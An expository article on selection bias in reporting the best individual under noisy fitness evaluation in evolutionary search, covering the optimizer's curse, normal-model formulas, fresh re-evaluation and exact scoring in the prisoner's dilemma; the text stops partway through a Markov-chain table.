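# Selection bias in reporting the best individual under noisy fitness evaluation, and fair comparison of optimisation runs

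## What does it mean to measure an individual's fitness with noise?

Many optimisation methods propose candidates, score each one and keep the candidate with the highest score. When the score depends partly on chance, the top score tends to go to a candidate that had good luck, and that luck does not carry over to further tests. Selection bias is the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds the average it would get over further tests. It is also called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It occurs wherever people search with noisy scores, whether they are tuning a simulated robot, evolving a game player or rewriting a prompt for a language model.

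If 50 game strategies each have a true win rate of one half and each plays ten games, any one of them has only about a one in eighteen chance of winning eight or more. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them will, and the best record averages about 8.4 wins. The strategy with that record can expect only 5 wins in its next ten games, because its true win rate was one half all along.

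### Evolutionary algorithms, runs and budgets

An evolutionary algorithm does this kind of picking repeatedly. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, called individuals. An individual can be a game strategy, a parameter setting, a prompt, or a policy (a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does). The algorithm evaluates every individual to get a fitness score, selects high scorers as parents, and produces offspring from them by variation, either changing one parent a little (mutation) or combining two (crossover). The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats.

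Noise causes harm during selection. Rakshit, Konar and Das (2016) point out in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* that a good solution with a bad score can be eliminated while a poor one with a good score survives and reproduces. This can happen without extreme luck. If two strategies play ten games each, one with a true win rate of 60 per cent will finish behind one with a true win rate of 50 per cent in about a quarter of comparisons.

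*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved players for a three-against-three maritime version of capture the flag. Each individual is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines, and a language model creates variation by rewriting the parent's code. During the search, each candidate plays three games against each opponent. The team compared these three-game scores with scores from 20 to 40 games and found a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Their p-value of 0.69 implies a sample of only about fifteen strategies, so a correlation as high as 0.5 would still fit the data. Because the correlation they found was so low, the team now uses three-game scores only for a coarse ranking and requires a candidate to play 20 games per opponent before the system confirms it as champion.

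A run is one complete, independent execution of such an algorithm. Its random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Running the same code with the same seed repeats the run, provided nothing else in the system varies. A new seed gives a new run, which may well end with a different individual.

"Seed" has other uses. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), which compares language models at playing games, uses it to mean a single evaluation of a fixed model. In the capture-the-flag work, the "seed strategies" are four handwritten programs from which evolution starts. A phrase like "averaged over five seeds" can therefore describe very different evidence, either five separate searches or five tests of one individual.

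The evaluation budget is the number of evaluations a run may use, and the end-of-run best is the individual the algorithm returns when the budget is used up. Budgets can be small. *The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Game Agent Optimisation* (2018) allowed 240 single games to tune an agent for the strategy game Planet Wars. *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms* (2017) gave each run 500 noisy evaluations on artificial test problems, which took so little compute that the whole search could be repeated 10,000 times.

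The unit used to measure the budget also matters. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, advise against reporting only generations (cycles of the algorithm), because the number of evaluations in a generation is not always clear. With noisy scores, "evaluation" is also ambiguous, since it may mean one game or the average of thirty. Li and colleagues gave their system and two rivals 400 iterations each, and they state that this equalised iterations but not computation, because their own system also played the long confirmation matches.

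### True fitness and recorded score

The true fitness of an individual is its expected score over all the randomness in its evaluation: the number its average would approach if someone could evaluate it for ever. The recorded score is what the search actually saw and selected by. In the standard model, which Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, set out in their survey,

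recorded score = true fitness + noise,

where the noise averages zero. Ideally the algorithm would work on the first term, but it can only measure the sum. Averaging helps slowly. If repeated scores of one fixed individual have standard deviation σ (the evaluation noise), the average of m independent scores has standard deviation σ/√m. For a strategy that wins half its games, σ is 0.5 for a single game scored as 1 or 0. Ten games bring that down to 0.16 and a hundred to 0.05, so each halving of the noise costs four times as many games.

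An individual's true fitness can be a value that no single evaluation could return. In the Planet Wars experiment, a win counted +1 and a loss −1, and draws were very rare. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its games and loses the rest has a true fitness of 0.2, but each evaluation returns +1 or −1.

*There is Noisy Lunch* (Merelo, Liberatore and colleagues, 2015) argues that fitness in games is itself a random variable, rather than a fixed value with noise added. It sampled individuals from three game-related searches, scored each one 100 times, and found that the shape of the score distribution differed between problems, generations and individuals. An earlier paper, *Studying and Tackling Noisy Fitness in Evolutionary Design of Game Characters* (Merelo, Castillo and colleagues, 2014), did the same for 20 Planet Wars players. The standard deviation rose from about 0.15 in the first generation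 to about 0.20 in the fiftieth, with average scores around 1. The gamma distribution, which is skewed, fitted the scores better than the normal distribution did, but it fitted only a few of the players well.

The definition still holds, because any random score with a finite mean splits into that mean and a deviation that averages zero, whatever the shape of its distribution. But the measurements cast doubt on the assumption that the noise is bell-shaped with the same σ for every individual. This assumption fails even in simple win-or-lose games, where the single-game σ is 0.5 for a player who wins half the time and 0.3 for one who wins nine games in ten. Formulas that use one σ for the whole population are approximations, usually good ones when the recorded score averages many games.

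### Where the noise comes from

Scores of one unchanged individual can vary for several reasons, and most real evaluations mix a few of them.

- Games and simulators contain chance events. The version of Ms. Pac-Man that Merelo and colleagues used has a random event that reverses the ghosts' direction.
- Opponents differ in strength, and the same opponent may play differently from one match to the next.
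- Starting states vary. Planet Wars drops the players on random planets, some better placed than others.
- The individual may itself act at random. Some evolved Planet Wars players choose their moves by probabilities, and a language model usually samples its words.
- A test uses a finite sample of items. A prompt that solves 60 per cent of all problems of some type may solve 70 per cent of the 25 it happens to meet.
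- An individual may have to learn before anyone can score it. Jin and Branke's example is a search over neural network designs, where the same design scores differently depending on the random weights from which training starts.

The evolutionary search in *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) combined two of these sources. The individuals were pipelines of small language models that write code, run it and try to repair it. Evaluating one pipeline on the full benchmark of 164 programming problems took about 15 minutes, so the search used 25 problems per generation, and solving one more by luck raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points. The best pipeline from one search had solved 22 of its 25 problems and the best from another 21. Over five passes through the full benchmark the order reversed, with the first averaging 93.8 problems out of 164 and the second 98.2. McAndrews concludes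 that such a search selects "lucky genomes". That seems right, although the reversal has a second possible cause. The later search balanced its samples by difficulty and the earlier one did not, so the scores of 22 and 21 came from problem sets chosen in different ways.

McAndrews recommends averaging three to five evaluations per individual or making the models deterministic. Determinism removes the randomness in sampling words but not in which 25 problems were drawn. Similarly, fixing a simulator's seeds makes the score repeatable, but the score can still be wrong. Jin and Branke note that repetition also can't average away the error of an approximate model used in place of a computationally intensive evaluation, because that error is the same every time. Learning anything new about an individual requires a fresh evaluation, with random draws that weren't used to select that individual.

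*Taking the GP Out of the Loop* (2025) shows one way to do this with simulated control tasks. Every episode during the search gets its own seed, and each competing optimiser receives the same sequence of seeds. A separate set of seeds, ten for example, then measures whichever setting the optimiser currently ranks best. Unlike a record of the highest score so far, which can never fall, the resulting curves sometimes go down during the search, because the optimiser may replace a good setting with a worse one that got a lucky score.

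A score can also change because the quantity being measured has changed, and more repetitions will not reveal this. In the capture-the-flag experiments, strategies evolved with ShinkaEvolve, one of the rival systems, won 78 per cent of games against opponents from the search and 34 per cent against opponents they had never met. Both figures came from twenty games per opponent, so noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The strategies have a different true fitness against each set of opponents. An expected score therefore means little unless the report specifies which opponents, starting states and test items it is averaged over.

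### Three quantities that reports confuse

In the opening case all 50 strategies were equally good, so it made no difference which one a run returned. Suppose instead that five of them have a true win rate of 70 per cent and the other 45 have a true win rate of 50 per cent. A run plays ten games with each strategy and returns the one with the best record, breaking ties at random. Over many runs, the best record averages 8.9 wins, and the returned strategy is one of the five better ones 58 per cent of the time. Three numbers that are equal when evaluation is exact and every run finds the same individual now differ.

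| Quantity | Value in the example, per ten games | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's recorded score | 8.9 wins on average | What score did the search select by? |
| The winner's true fitness | 7 or 5, depending on the run | How will this particular strategy do from now on? |
| The average true fitness of what the algorithm returns, over many runs | 6.2 | What can someone who runs this algorithm expect to get? |

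The search has only the recorded score to guide it, but that score is a poor forecast of a strategy's later performance. A winning record of nine out of ten comes from one of the better strategies only about 60 per cent of the time, and even those will average seven. Someone who wants to enter the strategy in a tournament only needs to know its true fitness. Choosing between two algorithms also requires knowing whether each would find a strategy as good a second time, and a single run gives little evidence of this because luck differs from run to run.

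Selection raises the first number above the second. If the noise has zero mean, a single score is right on average for an individual that wasn't chosen for that score. This makes one of McAndrews's results puzzling. The paper compares a single pass through the benchmark with the five-pass average for four pipelines, and the single pass is 5 to 7 per cent higher every time. Only one of the four pipelines came from the evolutionary search. Zero-mean noise should have put some of the other three below their averages, so either someone chose those single passes because they were good or the conditions changed between measurements.

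The second and third quantities are easy to confuse in published tables because both appear as a mean with a plus-or-minus figure. McAndrews reports 98.2 ± 3.4 problems over five runs for the best evolved pipeline. These runs are five tests of one finished individual, so the mean estimates its true fitness and the 3.4 is evaluation noise. Li and colleagues report a combined score of 0.526 ± 0.075 for their system over three runs, but these runs are complete searches that each ended with a different program. Their mean estimates the average score the algorithm delivers, and the 0.075 mostly reflects how much the searches differed, with some remaining noise from the final matches.

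Researchers have also disagreed about reporting the best result from several runs. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) recounts the exchange. Eiben and Jelasity held that practitioners often want the best solution found in a given number of runs and have little use for the average. Birattari and Dorigo accepted that running an algorithm many times and keeping the best result is legitimate, but objected that it should not serve as a measure of the algorithm because another researcher cannot reproduce that one result. Both sides have a point if one treats "run it ten times and keep the best" as an algorithm with ten times the budget. One can then average the true fitness of its output over repetitions of the whole procedure. With noisy scores, though, picking the best of ten runs by their recorded scores adds another round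 of selection, which favours the lucky run just as the search inside each run favoured the lucky individual.

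## Why does the best recorded score overstate the true fitness, and by how much?

Suppose two individuals both have a true fitness of zero, and each evaluation returns +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each score is right on average. The higher of the two scores is −1 only if both evaluations return −1, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so the best recorded score overstates the true fitness by 0.5 on average. This error comes entirely from keeping the higher score. The same bias occurs, though its size varies, with any larger number of individuals and any kind of zero-mean noise.

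### Unbiased scores, biased maximum

Write f for an individual's true fitness, y for its recorded score and E for an average over the noise. Let b be the individual that is truly best. The highest score in the population can never be lower than b's score, and b's score averages f_b, so

E[highest recorded score] ≥ E[y_b] = f_b = highest true fitness.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the direction of the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) proves that the two are equal only if the truly best individual gets the top score every time. If noise can put a worse individual first, the expected top score is too high. Van Hasselt points out that this also applies when researchers tune an algorithm's settings by hand and report the best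 result.

The inequality compares the top score with the best true fitness in the population. Selection bias is about the winner's own true fitness, which may be lower, because the winner may be the wrong individual. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for this case. With w for the winner,

y_w − f_w ≥ y_w − f_b ≥ y_b − f_b.

The left-hand step holds because no individual has a higher true fitness than b, and the right-hand step because no individual scored higher than w. The last expression is the noise in b's score, which averages zero, so the winner's excess averages zero or more. The chain also splits the selection bias into the overshoot, the amount by which the top score exceeds the best true fitness available, and the shortfall, the amount by which the winner's true fitness falls below that best.

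The best recorded score is biased upward even when each individual's score is unbiased. "Unbiased" means that the scores of one fixed individual, measured many times, average out to its true fitness. But the winner depends on the noise, and an individual that comes top has disproportionately often had its score raised by that noise. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, stresses that picking the top scorer still isn't a bad decision. It is the best choice available if all scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the individuals, although the winner's recorded score is too optimistic as a forecast of its true fitness.

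### Smith and Winkler's three alternatives

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They consider a decision maker who pays for an analysis of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value. They show that someone who regularly chooses this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

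Their simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero, and independent normal estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates, at 85 per cent of it for three equal alternatives, 103 per cent for four and 154 per cent for ten.

They then moved the alternatives apart, giving them true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and published a table in which the disappointment shrank quickly as Δ grew. That column was wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced it after a reader, Tim Nieman, alerted them to the error. Some of the rows are:

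| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected table, the disappointment still falls as the alternatives separate, but much more slowly. Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to their simulation model and don't say what it was. The original figures match the top estimate minus the value of the best alternative, rather than minus the value of the chosen one. At Δ = 1, the top estimate averages about 1.22 and the chosen alternative is worth about 0.68 on average, which gives the corrected 0.54. Subtracting the best alternative's value of 1 instead gives the original 0.22. The difference matters when checking a reported champion, because its future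 scores will centre on its own true fitness, not that of the best individual in the population. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the original page, with the uncorrected table, twelve years after the correction.

### The normal model

Three alternatives at fixed distances poorly represent a population of a hundred, so a more useful model lets true fitness vary between individuals. Suppose true fitness is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s (the population spread), and each recorded score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. We can then derive the winner's expected score and expected true fitness in four steps.

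1. Recorded scores vary for two unrelated reasons, so their variances add. The scores have mean μ and standard deviation √(s² + σ²).
2. The highest of n independent normal draws lies on average κ_n standard deviations above the mean. So the winner's recorded score averages μ + κ_n·√(s² + σ²). The factor κ_n is 0.56 for two individuals, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.
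3. Only part of an individual's lead over the mean is real. For normal variables, the expected true fitness of an individual with score y is μ + λ(y − μ), where λ = s²/(s² + σ²) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. The search ranks by score alone, so learning that an individual won adds nothing to what its score already indicates, and the rule holds for the winner too. Its true fitness averages μ + κ_n·s²/√(s² + σ²).
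4. Subtracting the true fitness from the recorded score leaves the selection bias, κ_n·σ²/√(s² + σ²).

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same result in a slightly different form and calls λ the reliability of the scores. The derivation is part of a general model of hiring panels, peer review and machine-learning leaderboards.

In a population of 100 with μ = 0, s = 2 and σ = 4, the noise in a single evaluation has twice the standard deviation of true fitness. The scores have a standard deviation of √20 = 4.47, and the winner's score averages 2.51 × 4.47 = 11.2. The reliability is 4/20, or one fifth, so the winner's true fitness averages only 2.2 and the other 9.0 points come from noise. If the search instead averages 16 evaluations of each individual, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 4/√16 = 1. The winner's recorded score then averages 5.6 and its true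 fitness 4.5.

| Evaluations of each individual | Noise in the recorded score | Reliability λ | Winner's recorded score | Winner's true fitness | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

The truly best of the 100 individuals has a true fitness of 5.0 on average. As the evaluations become more accurate, the search gets closer to finding that individual, but its top score falls. Someone who compared the first and third searches by their top scores would therefore choose the one that delivers an individual half as good.

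The formulas also come close to the exact results for the 50 game strategies in the previous section. When all 50 are equally good, the formulas overestimate the best recorded score by only about 0.2 wins. When five are better than the rest, the formulas give 9.0 wins for the best recorded score (exact value 8.9) and 5.7 for the winner's true fitness (exact value 6.2). They underestimate the winner's true fitness because a few good strategies among many ordinary ones don't form a bell curve.

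### When the ranking is mostly luck

The bias divided by the winner's lead over the population mean is σ²/(s² + σ²), or 1 − λ. The share of the lead that is luck therefore doesn't depend on the number of individuals. In the example above, it was 80 per cent with one evaluation per individual and 20 per cent with sixteen.

When the noise is much larger than the true differences, λ is close to zero and the ranking is nearly random. The winner is then an ordinary individual with a large favourable error, and the bias approaches κ_n·σ. This is the largest average bias possible at that noise level, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the population, and the two are equal when all individuals are equally good. When true differences dominate, the winner usually wins because it is better. Its error still tends to be favourable, but it is smaller, and the bias shrinks towards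 κ_n·σ²/s.

As an evolutionary search converges, the members of its population tend to become more alike, so s falls while σ stays the same. If s drops from 2 to 0.5 in the example with single evaluations, the winner's recorded lead over the mean falls only from 11.2 to 10.1, but its true lead falls from 2.2 to 0.2. When a language model makes small changes to one good prompt in a loop, s may be small relative to σ from the start.

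Reliability is easy to estimate roughly, because two independent scorings of the same individuals correlate at about λ. If one scoring is nearly exact, the correlation is about √λ, so λ is about the square of the correlation. Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.11 in the capture-the-flag work of Li and colleagues implies that λ is about 0.01, so almost all of a three-game lead would be luck. Even with a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the lead would be luck.

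### More candidates and fewer evaluations

The factor κ_n grows without limit but very slowly. Increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 raises it from 2.51 to 3.85. With s = 2 and σ = 4, the bias rises from 9.0 to 13.8 and the winner's true fitness from 2.2 to 3.4. The winner from a larger population is therefore fitter on average, but most of the increase in the top score comes from noise.

The bias grows much faster with population size if the total number of evaluations is fixed. Van Hasselt simulated a website that shows advertisements to 100,000 visitors, where every advertisement has a true click rate of 50 per cent. With 1,000 advertisements, each gets 100 visitors, and the best recorded click rate overstates the truth by more than 15 percentage points. The formula gives 16 points for this case, and 0.8 for ten advertisements with the same total number of visitors. Van Hasselt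 also describes an experiment by Varma and Simon, who tuned a classifier on artificial data with a true error rate of 50 per cent. The best setting had a recorded error of 41.7 per cent.

Repeating evaluations reduces the bias at a rate that depends on how much the individuals differ in true fitness. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, derives the bias for two equally good options. If single observations of them have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and each gets m observations, the bias is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2π)) divided by √m, so halving it takes four times the data. The bias falls faster when the individuals truly differ, because less noisy scores also make the ranking less random. In the table above, 16 times as many evaluations cut the bias by a factor of eight.

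These rates only hold for the part of the error that changes from one evaluation to the next. Repeating evaluations on a fixed set of test problems doesn't remove the luck in which problems were chosen. Arbuzov calculates a similar limit for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models scored by language-model judges. One judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09 points on the paper's scale, and ten judges with unrelated preferences overstate it by 0.66. If the judges' preferences for particular models correlate at 0.9, ten judges overstate it by 1.07, and adding more can't reduce this below 0.89. These figures come from assumed noise levels, so the size of the limit for a real panel would have to be measured.

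### Unequal noise

So far every individual has had the same σ. If some scores are noisier than others, the noisy individuals win too often. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, with errors in their estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.1. The bidder with the noisiest estimate wins 20.5 per cent of the auctions and the most precise bidder 0.85 per cent. The noisiest bidder also overpays most when it wins, by 1.41 on average against 0.30 for the most precise. A bidder with a perfect estimate would win only if the other nine all guessed too low, about once in 500 auctions. (With just two bidders and symmetric errors each wins half the time, so this effect needs at least three.)

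Arbuzov also cites Pennsylvania's school rankings, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 per cent, four times as many as their share would predict. An average over fewer pupils is noisier, so extreme scores are more likely. In an evolutionary search, a new individual evaluated once has the same advantage over a survivor evaluated thirty times.

When some scores are noisier than others, picking the highest can lead to a worse choice as well as an overstated fitness. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates charity rankings in which the true effects of 30 programmes come from one distribution, but the estimates for half of them are four times as noisy. One of the noisy programmes ranked first 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the highest-scoring programme from the less noisy half saved nearly twice as many lives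 on average. With unequal noise, picking the highest score is therefore not the best rule unless the search first shrinks each score towards the mean according to how noisy it is.

### Heavy tails

The bias depends on the shape of the noise as well as its standard deviation σ, because the best score comes from the upper tail. Suppose 100 equally good individuals all get the same ordinary score, except that each has a one in a hundred chance of a much higher one. At least one individual gets the higher score 63 per cent of the time, and the best score is on average 6.3σ above the true fitness, compared with 2.5σ for normal noise. If the rare event is instead a crash that ruins the score, the winner is one of the many individuals that didn't crash, and the bias is only 0.1σ. A bound that van Hasselt quotes implies that the bias cannot exceed σ·√(n − 1) for any noise distribution, which is about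 10σ for 100 individuals.

Heavy-tailed noise also changes what a very high score means. In the normal model, a fixed share λ of any lead is real, so a higher score always indicates a better individual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail. The paper studies errors in the learned reward scores used to train language models, but part of its argument applies to sums of random variables in general. Suppose each score is the true value plus an independent error, and only cases scoring above some threshold are kept. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the kept cases falls back to the population average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score most likely comes from a single enormous error. If the error has light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value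 of the kept cases keeps rising with the threshold.

With heavy-tailed errors, a better score indicates better true fitness only up to a point, after which it can indicate worse true fitness. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result. With normal errors, the correlation between a measure and its goal weakens only very slowly as one pushes the measure up, but with power-law errors it can turn negative.

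The size of the overstatement depends on the type of score. A win rate or a pass rate has a ceiling, which limits the error in any single evaluation, and averages over many games are close to normally distributed. Scores without a ceiling, such as trading profits, can have larger errors. Heavy tails in true fitness reduce the overstatement, as titotal notes, because an individual far ahead of the rest doesn't need luck to win. The five strong strategies among fifty were a mild case of this.

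### Errors that all candidates share

Errors that raise or lower every score by the same amount can't change which individual scores highest. In the example at the start of this section, suppose one coin toss decides both scores. Both are then +1 or both are −1, so the top score averages zero and has no bias. Smith and Winkler use a case like this to show that positive correlation between the errors reduces the disappointment, and they expect such correlation to be common in practice. For instance, plans for developing the same oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there.

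A search can create such correlation deliberately by giving every individual the same test problems, opponents or starting positions. Suppose half the noise variance in the example with s = 2 and σ = 4 is common to all 100 individuals. Only the other half then affects the ranking, so the bias falls from 9.0 to 5.8 and the winner's true fitness rises from 2.2 to 2.9 without extra evaluations. The shared error remains in the reported score, however. If the common problems happen to be easy, every score is too high, including the winner's, and this error averages out only over searches with different problems.

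Negative correlation between scores makes the bias larger, and games between members of a population produce it because one player's win is another's loss. If two equal players meet once and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, the top score is always +1, so the bias is 1 instead of the 0.5 it would be if the two scores were independent.

### A lucky winner in particle physics

Evolutionary computation has long had its own examples of this effect. Theorists of evolution strategies call it overvaluation. Arnold and Beyer's *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* uses the term for a parent that keeps an old lucky score because the algorithm never evaluates it again. A particularly clear practical case comes from physicists preparing to look for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider.

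In *PhysicsGP*, Cranmer and Bowman used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to separate collisions that might contain a Higgs boson from background. Each individual was a set of arithmetic formulas that accepted or rejected a simulated collision. A typical fitness measure was the expected number of signal events accepted, divided by the square root of the expected number of background events accepted. Evaluation took most of the computing time, so the system could score individuals on a random sample of the simulated data.

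Cranmer and Bowman rescored one winning individual on many other samples of 400 events each. Its score in the last generation of the search was about three standard deviations above its average on these samples. An individual picked in advance would score that high on a random sample only about one time in a thousand. But Cranmer and Bowman's searches went through thousands of programs, perhaps millions, and the highest score among just 450 equally good individuals is on average three standard deviations above their true fitness. They also explain that the winner's score was high because individuals with upward fluctuations are more likely to win.

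They drew two rules from this. During the search, the noise in a score should be about as large as the smallest improvement worth detecting, since computing time spent on greater precision is wasted. At the end, the winner should be chosen on a large test sample. This makes the choice more reliable and reduces the bias, but some bias remains if the reported score comes from the same sample, because the winner is the individual that scored best on it.

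## When does evaluating the winner again remove the bias?

The bias that remains in Cranmer and Bowman's procedure disappears if they pick the winner and then score it again with new random draws. This works for any kind of individual and any method of selection, as long as the new scores don't affect the choice.

### Why fresh scores are unbiased

Let D be everything the search recorded. Suppose someone picks an individual w from D by any rule, evaluates it another m times with new draws, and averages the new results to get z̄. Three steps show that, on average, z̄ equals w's true fitness.

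1. Once D is known, w is one particular individual, say number 17.
2. The new draws are independent of D, so each new score of number 17 averages f₁₇, just as it would if somebody had pulled number 17 out of a hat. Therefore E[z̄ | D] = f_w.
3. This is true for every possible D, so it is also true on average over searches: E[z̄ − f_w] = 0.

Step 2 fails for the recorded score, because that score is part of D. The proof doesn't use the selection rule, so it holds however lucky the winner's recorded score was.

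The standard error of z̄ is σ/√m, as for any average of m independent scores. In the earlier population of 100, with s = 2 and σ = 4, the winner's recorded score averages 11.2 and its true fitness averages 2.2. Sixteen fresh evaluations give a standard error of 1, so the new average will usually be within two points of the winner's true fitness. One fresh evaluation is also unbiased, but it is typically off by about 4. Estimating a win rate near one half to within five percentage points 95 per cent of the time takes about 400 games.

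Re-evaluation corrects the winner's reported fitness but does not improve the winner. If the search returned an individual whose true fitness is 2.2, its true fitness will still be 2.2 after the most careful retest.

The new evaluations must redraw every source of randomness that true fitness averages over. This is easy to get wrong when the individual has to learn before it can be scored. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to experiments with programs that learn from rewards, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an agent, which is one learner with its own history, from the algorithm that produces many such agents. If a search chose a learning rate by training one agent with it, playing more games with that agent gives an unbiased estimate for the agent, but an unbiased estimate for the learning rate requires training new agents. The workflow that Patterson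 and colleagues recommend does this, because it runs the experiment again after choosing the settings.

### How the bias gets back in

An evaluation is fresh only until somebody selects by it. Most of the ways to spoil a retest come down to this.

Averaging the old scores with the new ones removes only part of the selection bias. With k old evaluations and m new ones, a fraction k/(k + m) of the bias remains. In the example with one evaluation per individual, the bias was 9.0. Pooling the old evaluation with four new ones leaves a bias of 1.8, and pooling it with sixteen leaves 0.5. Discarding the old score loses some data, but that score is the only one known to be biased.

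Another is to re-evaluate several finalists and report the highest new average. Suppose the ten top scorers out of the 100 each get sixteen fresh evaluations. The best new average then overstates that finalist's true fitness by about 0.7. The second round is still well worth doing, because the individual it picks has a true fitness of about 4, compared with 2.2 for the original winner. But an unbiased estimate of that individual's fitness requires a further set of evaluations, made after the choice.

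Schmitt, Rey-Coyrehourcq and colleagues (2015), in *Half a billion simulations*, used an evolutionary algorithm to set five unknown parameters in a model of how early towns grew. Each evaluation was a batch of 100 simulations, and the team knew that some settings would score well by chance. When the search ended, they ran 10,000 more simulations for each of the 200 settings it proposed. They then dropped every setting that another one beat on the three goals of the calibration, which left 62, and kept the 29 whose error was at most 10 per cent on each goal. Selecting on the new scores brings back some bias, but probably only a little, since the noise in an average of 10,000 simulations is a tenth of that in an average of 100.

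Retesting a single individual can also give a biased result if the tester repeats the test until they like the score. Running the sixteen-evaluation test five times and reporting the best of the five averages adds 1.2 points. Stopping early after a good score also biases the result upwards, but less visibly. Suppose a strategy with a true win rate of one half plays one game. If it wins, the tester stops and reports 100 per cent. If it loses, the tester allows a second game and reports the average of the two. The expected report is 62.5 per cent. The proof above holds only if m is fixed in advance, or at least chosen without looking at the scores.

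A pass mark has a similar effect. If a system confirms a champion only when it wins at least 13 of 20 new games, a strategy with a true win rate of one half passes 13 per cent of the time, and it averages 13.7 wins when it passes. The match is a reasonable filter, but its score shouldn't be the one reported if candidates that fail are replaced by the next.

In the slowest version, researchers spend months looking at the test result, changing the search and testing on the same held-out data again. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a large study of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In that study, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had scored their models against the same public test data many times. Large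 test sets may be part of the reason. With 10,000 items and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 100 equally good models would score only about one point above its true accuracy.

### Scoring without sampling error

Sometimes nobody needs to sample at all. If an evaluation has a manageable number of possible outcomes with known probabilities, true fitness is just a sum:

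true fitness = Σ (probability of the outcome × score in that outcome).

When fitness evaluation has no noise, the recorded score equals the true fitness, and the top scorer is the best individual in the population. Luck has not inflated its score, so there is no selection bias and no reason to evaluate the winner again.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference this can make. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player independently cooperates with probability 1/2. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so a player's exact expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

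Suppose 50 such players each play ten rounds against an opponent of the same kind. The payoff from one round has a standard deviation of 1.92, so the ten-round average has a standard deviation of 0.61. The factor κ for 50 players is, by coincidence, also 2.25, so the best player records about 2.25 + 2.25 × 0.61 = 3.6 points a round, more than the 3 points paid for mutual cooperation. The chance that at least one of the 50 averages over 3 is better than 99 per cent. All 50 players choose by tossing a coin, but anyone reading the best one's record might conclude that evolution had found a way to exploit its opponents. A hundred fresh ten-round games would bring the estimate back to about 2.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The expected payoff can also be calculated exactly, with a one-line sum that gives 2.25.

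### Strategies that remember the last round

Coin tossers are easy because every round is the same. Most interesting strategies react to what happened before, and listing every possible ten-round game would mean summing over about a million sequences. If each player looks back only one round, a Markov chain does the job with four states. (A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one.)

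Nowak (2026) sets out the method in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*. A strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each result of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Player 1's list is p and player 2's is q. If player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected, player 1 cooperates in the next round with probability p_CD and player 2 with probability q_DC. The chance that both cooperate is p_CD × q_DC, and the chances of the other three results are calculated in the same way. The four-by-four table M contains these probabilities for all four starting states.

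Take two copies of a forgiving player. It cooperates 99 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates, and one third of the time after its opponent defects. This is a version of a strategy called generous tit-for-tat, with occasional slips. Its table is:

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| CD | 0.330 | 0.003 | 0.660 | 0.007 |
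| DC | 0.330 | 0.660 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
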